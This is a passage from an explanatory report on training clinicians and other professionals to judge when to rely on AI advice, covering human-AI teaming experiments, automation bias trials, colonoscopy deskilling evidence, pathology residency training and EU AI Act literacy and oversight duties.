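In one experiment, 150 crowdworkers answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with 50 in each of three conditions. A simulated AI was always right on some topics, such as music or films, and always wrong on others. After each of nine training examples, the trained participants saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples from the edge of the region around that example, then wrote their own rule for when to trust the AI. In the test, they could answer each of 15 questions themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. An untrained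 group could see the AI's answer before deciding, which gave them an advantage.

The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions and wrong on eight. The published averages imply approximately these rates:

| | Handed over when the AI was right | Handed over when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 60% | 51% |
| Untrained, AI's answer visible | 61% | 39% |

The trained group therefore relied on wrong answers more often. Some of them may have pressed the button to save typing when they expected the AI to agree with them. When they answered for themselves, they scored 67.6 out of 100, against 57.6 for the untrained group, so they had learned something about when to trust their own judgement. The two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving overall scores of 58.2 for the trained group and 57.6 for the untrained group.

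Only 25 of the 50 trained participants wrote accurate rules. They scored about nine points higher than the other 25, but people who learn a lesson well may also be better at the task, as with the rule in prostate grading. Even the participants who wrote accurate rules often failed to follow them.

In a later study, the researchers wrote the rules for the participants. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, describe a method for finding the regions automatically:

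1. People do the task alone and then with the AI, without training. The researchers record who was right on each case and when people used the AI's answer.
2. A neural network places similar cases close together, as in the SMILY image search.
3. An algorithm looks for a neighbourhood in which one rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would correct the most mistakes that people currently make. It avoids neighbourhoods that are too small, too large or too mixed, then looks for the next one.
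4. A language model describes the neighbourhood in words. The algorithm finds a case outside it that fits the description and a case inside it that does not, and the language model revises the description. After a few rounds, "highway during the night" became an uncongested highway at night.

The third step targets people's mistakes in using the AI rather than the AI's own mistakes. For example, if pathologists grade 30 of 40 biopsies with crushed tissue correctly alone but only 24 with the model, the rule "ignore the model" would add six correct grades. If they already ignored the model on crushed tissue, the rule would add none, and the algorithm would leave it out however poor the model was. The method also can't improve grading where pathologist and model are both wrong, since neither rule would help.

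Mozannar and colleagues tested the rules by asking people whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light. About 50 people in each group judged 20 photographs.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| With the AI and general information about it | 77.2% |
| The same, plus practice with feedback | 80.4% |
| The same, plus practice with feedback and rules | 82.6% |

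General information included the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on certain types of photograph. Full training added a statistically significant 5.4 points over general information alone, while practice with feedback alone did not add a significant amount. The difference between full training and practice with feedback alone could be due to chance, so the rules taught in full training may not have caused the gain. Participants used the AI's answer for 25.5% of photographs after full training and 16.5% with general information only, which suggests that the training did not work by making them suspicious of the AI. The results do not distinguish between cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

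Training made no difference when other participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5, a much older model: they scored 74.4% with training and 75.0% without it. The AI was far more accurate than the participants were on their own (72.9% compared with 52.8%), and its explanations often expressed uncertainty, which may have been enough to warn them without training. Rules of this kind probably help most when a person and a model are about equally accurate but make mistakes on different cases.

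### Judging what the model cannot know

All these methods need a right answer to teach from, but there is often none for child protection workers who screen reports of maltreatment. Workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a model's predictions since 2016, yet *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) found that they had little or no opportunity to learn how to work with the model.

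In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) propose training people to weigh a model's prediction against information that they have and the model lacks, which they call critical use. In a randomised online experiment, novices practised screening child maltreatment cases with a model's help. They learned to use written accounts of the families, which the model could not access, and their disagreements with the model came to resemble those of experienced workers.

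The comparison with experienced workers doesn't measure how often the novices rejected right or wrong predictions, and experienced workers can share a mistaken habit. But the approach fits borderline prostate grades, which often have no agreed right answer. A pathologist may also know that the patient has had hormone treatment, which can change how glands look.

A pathologist also needs to learn which information is irrelevant to the grade. A high PSA does not turn a pattern 3 gland into pattern 4. Doctors combine PSA with the grade when they choose a treatment, so if she raised the grade because of a high PSA, they would count the same evidence twice.

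### Rules and prompts during the work

Pathologists have to remember to apply their training, whereas software can apply a rule to every case. The simplest rule is that pathologists decide before seeing the model's advice, as in a second read. Gu and colleagues report that prompts to think first have shown promise in reducing over-reliance in general experiments. They also warn that such prompts could bias doctors against a model and lead them to dismiss its correct advice.

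People who decide first can still accept bad advice. The medical students ranked their diagnoses before they used the chatbot, and 26 of the 185 still became less accurate. Deciding first also does not help a pathologist choose between her grade and the model's when they differ. It could still support training, because she could use her recorded first grades to see which kinds of bad advice she tends to accept.

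Prompts can also give information about the case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 doctors with AI training, who diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

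The score again combines sound and flawed cases, so the gain could have come from rejecting errors, accepting good advice or both. The traffic light also worked as a second opinion. If all the models shared a weakness, the light could be green for a wrong answer. Doctors may also ignore a warning, as some pathologists did in the larynx study.

Extra prompts may lower accuracy. When Mozannar and colleagues displayed their rules during the exam questions without first teaching them, accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 75.0% without the rules, though the difference could be due to chance.

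### What a fair trial in cancer grading would need

A decisive trial would randomly assign pathologists to training on a grading model's weak areas or to an equally long session of general information about the model. Both groups should practise grading the same number of biopsies with feedback, because otherwise the first group might improve only from extra practice. Each group should also grade some biopsies without the model, to show whether the training had changed their own grading. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes a cancer diagnosis experiment that made a similar separation by randomising AI help during training independently of AI help during the task.

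The test would use archived biopsies on which specialists clearly agree, so that any other grade is wrong. Borderline biopsies would need a separate analysis. For each clear biopsy, half of the pathologists in each group could see the correct grade, such as Grade Group 2, and half a wrong one, such as Grade Group 3. Comparing the two halves would show the effect of wrong advice on the same tissue, which is impossible when a model's errors fall on the hardest slides.

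The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones and include grades that are too high and too low, as Rosbach and colleagues arranged for their estimates. Some should fall outside the areas covered in training, to test whether pathologists become careless there. Most of the advice should be correct. Half of the recommendations in the traffic-light trial were wrong, which could teach pathologists to distrust a good model. The trial's registry entry also describes two useful precautions, showing everyone the same pre-generated advice and randomising the order of the cases.

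The main results would be the shares of wrong and correct advice that each group accepted, reported separately. Such a trial need not be very large. Suppose untrained pathologists accept 30% of wrong grades and training halves this to 15%. Each group would need about 118 independent responses to wrong advice for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One pathologist's responses tend to resemble each other, so if each pathologist saw ten wrong grades and the correlation within each pathologist's responses were 0.1, the number needed would rise by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 224 responses, or 23 pathologists per group. Ruling out a small fall in the acceptance of correct advice could require a larger trial.

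The researchers should test everyone again after several months, on new biopsies and without a refresher, because training is of little use to a hospital if the benefit fades quickly. If the developer has updated the model by then, the retest should include the new version, because pathologists who remember the old version's weak areas might reject grades that are now correct.

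## How can trainee pathologists learn with a model and still build skills of their own?

Trainees can probably learn with a model and still build their own skills if they record a grade for each biopsy before seeing the model's, then discuss any differences with a supervisor. Some pathologists who teach recommend this order, though they rely more on reasoning than on trials. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken doctors' skills concerns experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies.

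To reject a model's incorrect grade of 4+3, a pathologist has to see for herself that the glands marked as pattern 4 are really pattern 3 glands cut at an angle. She learns to do this by grading many biopsies and finding out where she went wrong. A resident (a doctor training in a specialty) who always sees the model's grade first gets less of this practice. She may then be poor at catching the model's errors when that becomes her responsibility.

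### Skills never learned, lost or learned wrongly

In *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, a 2025 article in The Lancet, Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol separate three risks.

| Risk | What happens | Possible example in grading |
|---|---|---|
| Never-skilling | A trainee does not acquire the skill | A resident has never had to estimate the share of pattern 4 herself |
| Deskilling | A doctor loses a skill she had | A specialist stops searching unmarked cores closely and gets worse at it |
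| Mis-skilling | A doctor picks up the model's errors or bias | A resident learns to call borderline glands pattern 4 because the model does |

Practicing without the model early in training should help prevent never-skilling, and regular unaided work later should help prevent deskilling. Neither kind of practice protects a resident from mis-skilling if she checks her answers against the model's.

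The model that Saraf and colleagues tested put 16 of 24 Grade Group 2 cancers in Grade Group 3. A resident who graded all 24 correctly but used the model as an answer key would think she had got at least 16 wrong, and she might start to grade higher.

Experienced pathologists face these risks too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career, and that a doctor with long general experience may know little about a particular kind of case. A pathologist who starts to report prostate biopsies after 20 years on breast cancer is in some ways a trainee again.

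Never-skilling, in which trainees rely on AI and never develop a skill themselves, is so far more a prediction than a finding. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, argues that the effect of AI on learning depends on how and when teachers introduce it. The evidence about deskilling, the loss of skills already learned, is more direct, but it comes from another field.

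### What happened in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to colonoscopies done without AI after four Polish centres began using AI routinely.

The study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, and the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. After that, doctors did colonoscopies with or without AI at random, according to The ASCO Post. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

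| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Patients with bowel cancer found | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so about 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 had an adenoma detected. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The rate fell at all four centres, though The Hospitalist notes that the size of the fall varied greatly between them. A commentary quoted by Scimex called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

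The main weakness is that the study had no group of doctors who worked without AI during the same months. A heavier workload in the new year, or patients who differed in ways other than age and sex, could also have lowered the rate. The random use of AI does not solve this, because it began only after AI arrived, and the study compares that period with the one before.

The doctors may also have missed mostly less dangerous growths. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the average number of advanced adenomas (those that are larger or look more abnormal) rose from 0.22 to 0.28. Multiplying these figures by the share of patients with an adenoma gives about 6.3 advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. The study found too few cancers to show whether cancer detection changed.

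It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill or just paid less attention. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspects over-reliance. Doctors this experienced seem unlikely to forget in about three months how to recognise an adenoma, especially as they were still doing some colonoscopies without AI. They may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks. If so, their detection rate should recover soon after they stop using AI, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

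For pathologists, the nearest equivalent is searching a slide for a small cancer. Someone used to a crosshair may search less thoroughly without one. The study provides much less evidence about grading, where the difficulty is judging glands the pathologist has already noticed. It provides no evidence about never-skilling, since none of the doctors were beginners.

Pathologists could test for deskilling more rigorously than colonoscopists can, because slides can be stored and graded later. Before adopting a model, a laboratory could have its pathologists grade a set of archived biopsies without help, then repeat the test every year with a similar set. A laboratory without a model could do the same for comparison. For now, pathologists disagree about how AI will affect their skills. *Making Pathologists Ready for the New Artificial Intelligence Era* (Vos, Hebeda and colleagues, 2025) cites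 a survey by Sarwar and colleagues in which 26% of respondents thought AI would erode their skills, 21% thought it would improve them and 34% expected no effect.

### The case for grading alone first

Ioulia Chatzistamou, a professor of pathology in South Carolina, argues in *The Most Important AI Skill?* (2026) that trainees need time to examine cases before they see an algorithm's suggestions. She thinks basic diagnostic skills must come first, though she does not want to keep AI out of training. Pathologists build these skills by reviewing thousands of cases and correcting their errors. She adds that trainees should learn "how uncertainty feels" before a machine offers an answer.

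The prostate grading model that Bulten and colleagues tested gave every gland a single colour. A resident who saw the colours first might not realise that specialists would disagree about a borderline gland.

Trainees also need to learn from easy cases, even though a model could take them over. Vos and colleagues give the example of a system that detects and reports basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Residents would still have to learn the full range of the cancer's appearances, because other tumours, including melanoma, can be mistaken for it and the system might miss or mislabel them. A resident who sees only the prostate biopsies a model finds difficult may never learn how much normal glands vary.

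A resident learns more from a first reading if she can return to it later. Many laboratory computer systems overwrite or delete a trainee's draft report once a senior pathologist signs the case out, according to CAP Today. Dibson Dibe Gondim of the University of Louisville built software that lets residents save cases and review the corrections. If such a system also stored the model's grade, a resident could see whether she tends to grade higher or lower than her supervisors, and on which biopsies she changed a correct grade because of the model's.

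Reading a slide before seeing the model's grade does not guarantee a careful reading. A resident who knows that the grade is one click away may guess quickly, much as one of the English pathologists put off a stain because she expected the model to flag the focus. A supervisor can make guessing harder by asking which glands the resident counted as pattern 4, and why, before either of them opens the model's output.

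### The case for using a model early

Supervisors have limited time, but a model can respond to every biopsy a resident grades, and it may help beginners most. In *AI Support in Training Tomorrow's Pathologists* (Allerton, 2025), Min Zhu and colleagues tested this with 15 American pathology residents, five from each of the first three years of training. The residents read prostate biopsies alone and then with AI, which they could turn on only after finishing the first reading. With AI, their diagnoses and Gleason scores were more accurate, and the junior residents came closer to the level of the senior ones.

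UroToday (2024) describes a similar result in two junior pathologists, who improved to the level of senior colleagues at detecting prostate cancer when they used a model.

These results show that inexperienced readers do better while using a model, but not that they learned anything, since a resident who copied an accurate model's answers would also improve. The interview includes no figures for the gains and no mention of a later test without AI. Zhu's team is also developing the software it tested.

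An invented example shows why a later test matters. Two groups of residents each start by grading 55 of 100 biopsies correctly. After six months, they grade new biopsies with and without the model.

| How they trained | Correct with the model | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the model's grade first | 75 | 58 |
| Graded alone, then saw the model's grade | 75 | 68 |

A study that tested both groups only with the model would find no difference, although one had learned far more. The residents who can grade 68 biopsies alone are also better able to notice when the model is wrong. In a real trial, the group that saw the model's grade first could learn more instead, and researchers would again need the results in the last column to find out.

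Beginners may need some help first. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps a novice becomes useless or even disruptive once she knows the subject. A resident who has never seen cribriform glands will not learn much by guessing what they are. She could start with clear, labelled examples, then grade biopsies alone, and add the model's output later. Specialists should check the labels on those first examples, or she could learn the model's errors along with the patterns.

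Teachers can also ask trainees to criticise a model's output. One proposal in The Pathologist for teaching thyroid samples is to give students an AI-generated interpretation and ask what it misses, which features should decide the patient's treatment and how they would explain the remaining uncertainty to a doctor. A similar prostate exercise could give residents a proposed Gleason score of 3+4 and ask them to find the glands that justify the 4.

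Trainees may not need to preserve every skill. Grover, who writes about medical education, argues that insisting on manual work is inefficient where a safe automated method exists, so teachers should decide which skills to maintain and which to let go. Measuring tumour length might be one to let go, provided trainees can still recognise a bad measurement. Grading is a poor skill to let go as long as hospitals count on pathologists to catch the model's mistakes.

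### What curricula and professional bodies ask for

Residency programmes have been slow to cover AI. Vos and colleagues reviewed training documents and found that the Dutch national programme mentioned AI only briefly, as a new development that training should adapt to, without explaining how. In a 2017 proposal, the College of American Pathologists did not mention AI specifically but expected residents to learn how to evaluate and introduce a new test or instrument.

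Vos and colleagues propose adding "using AI in diagnostic pathology practice" to the list of entrustable professional activities, tasks a trainee may do unsupervised once she has shown she is competent. She would need to know how developers build and test a model, when not to use it, and how to interpret its output for a particular patient. For example, a tool built to find carcinoma that has spread to a lymph node cannot detect lymphoma, another cancer that enlarges the node. She would also need to know her own limits, including the risks of automation bias and deskilling, and be able to explain in a report why she disagreed with the model's output.

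Supervisors could assess a trainee by observing her work with AI or by having her present a case in which a pathologist and a model disagreed. A presentation would show whether she could explain one disagreement, but not how often she accepted wrong grades. To measure that, supervisors would need to test her on cases where some of the model's grades were deliberately wrong. To check her own grading, they would also need to test her without a model.

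All this takes time from other training. Vos and colleagues think the Netherlands should reconsider its trend towards shorter residencies, or let residents specialise earlier. In its response to the *House of Lords Science & Technology Committee consultation* (2026), Britain's Royal College of Pathologists asked for protected time to train clinicians. The college has supported the use of AI since at least its *Position statement on Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), and in March 2026 it was consulting members on an update.

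The College of American Pathologists told Congress in February 2026 that "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses", CAP Today reports. The college wants local pathologists to evaluate how well an AI system performs, so they need to grade well enough themselves to judge it. In 2025 the college announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI. Brian Anderson of the coalition says in Path News Network's *CAP25* (2025) that the two organizations will develop material to train pathologists.

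### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them, including hospitals, to train their staff. Article 4 originally required them to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, suited to what their staff know and how they use the system, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

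*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the law prescribes no standard course or certificate. The regulator advises organisations to keep records of what they do, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of their duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. Before the amendment, the European Commission had warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. In the survey that followed Google's training, about half of the pathologists who answered did not mention the main rule, which supports that warning.

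The EU AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which will probably include most grading models because EU law already regulates them as medical devices. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, suppliers must design a system so that these people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output.

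The 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. A model already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A resident who starts a five-year programme in 2026 could therefore do much of her training before the oversight rules apply to the model she uses. The literacy duty already applies, but her hospital can still decide how many biopsies she grades alone.
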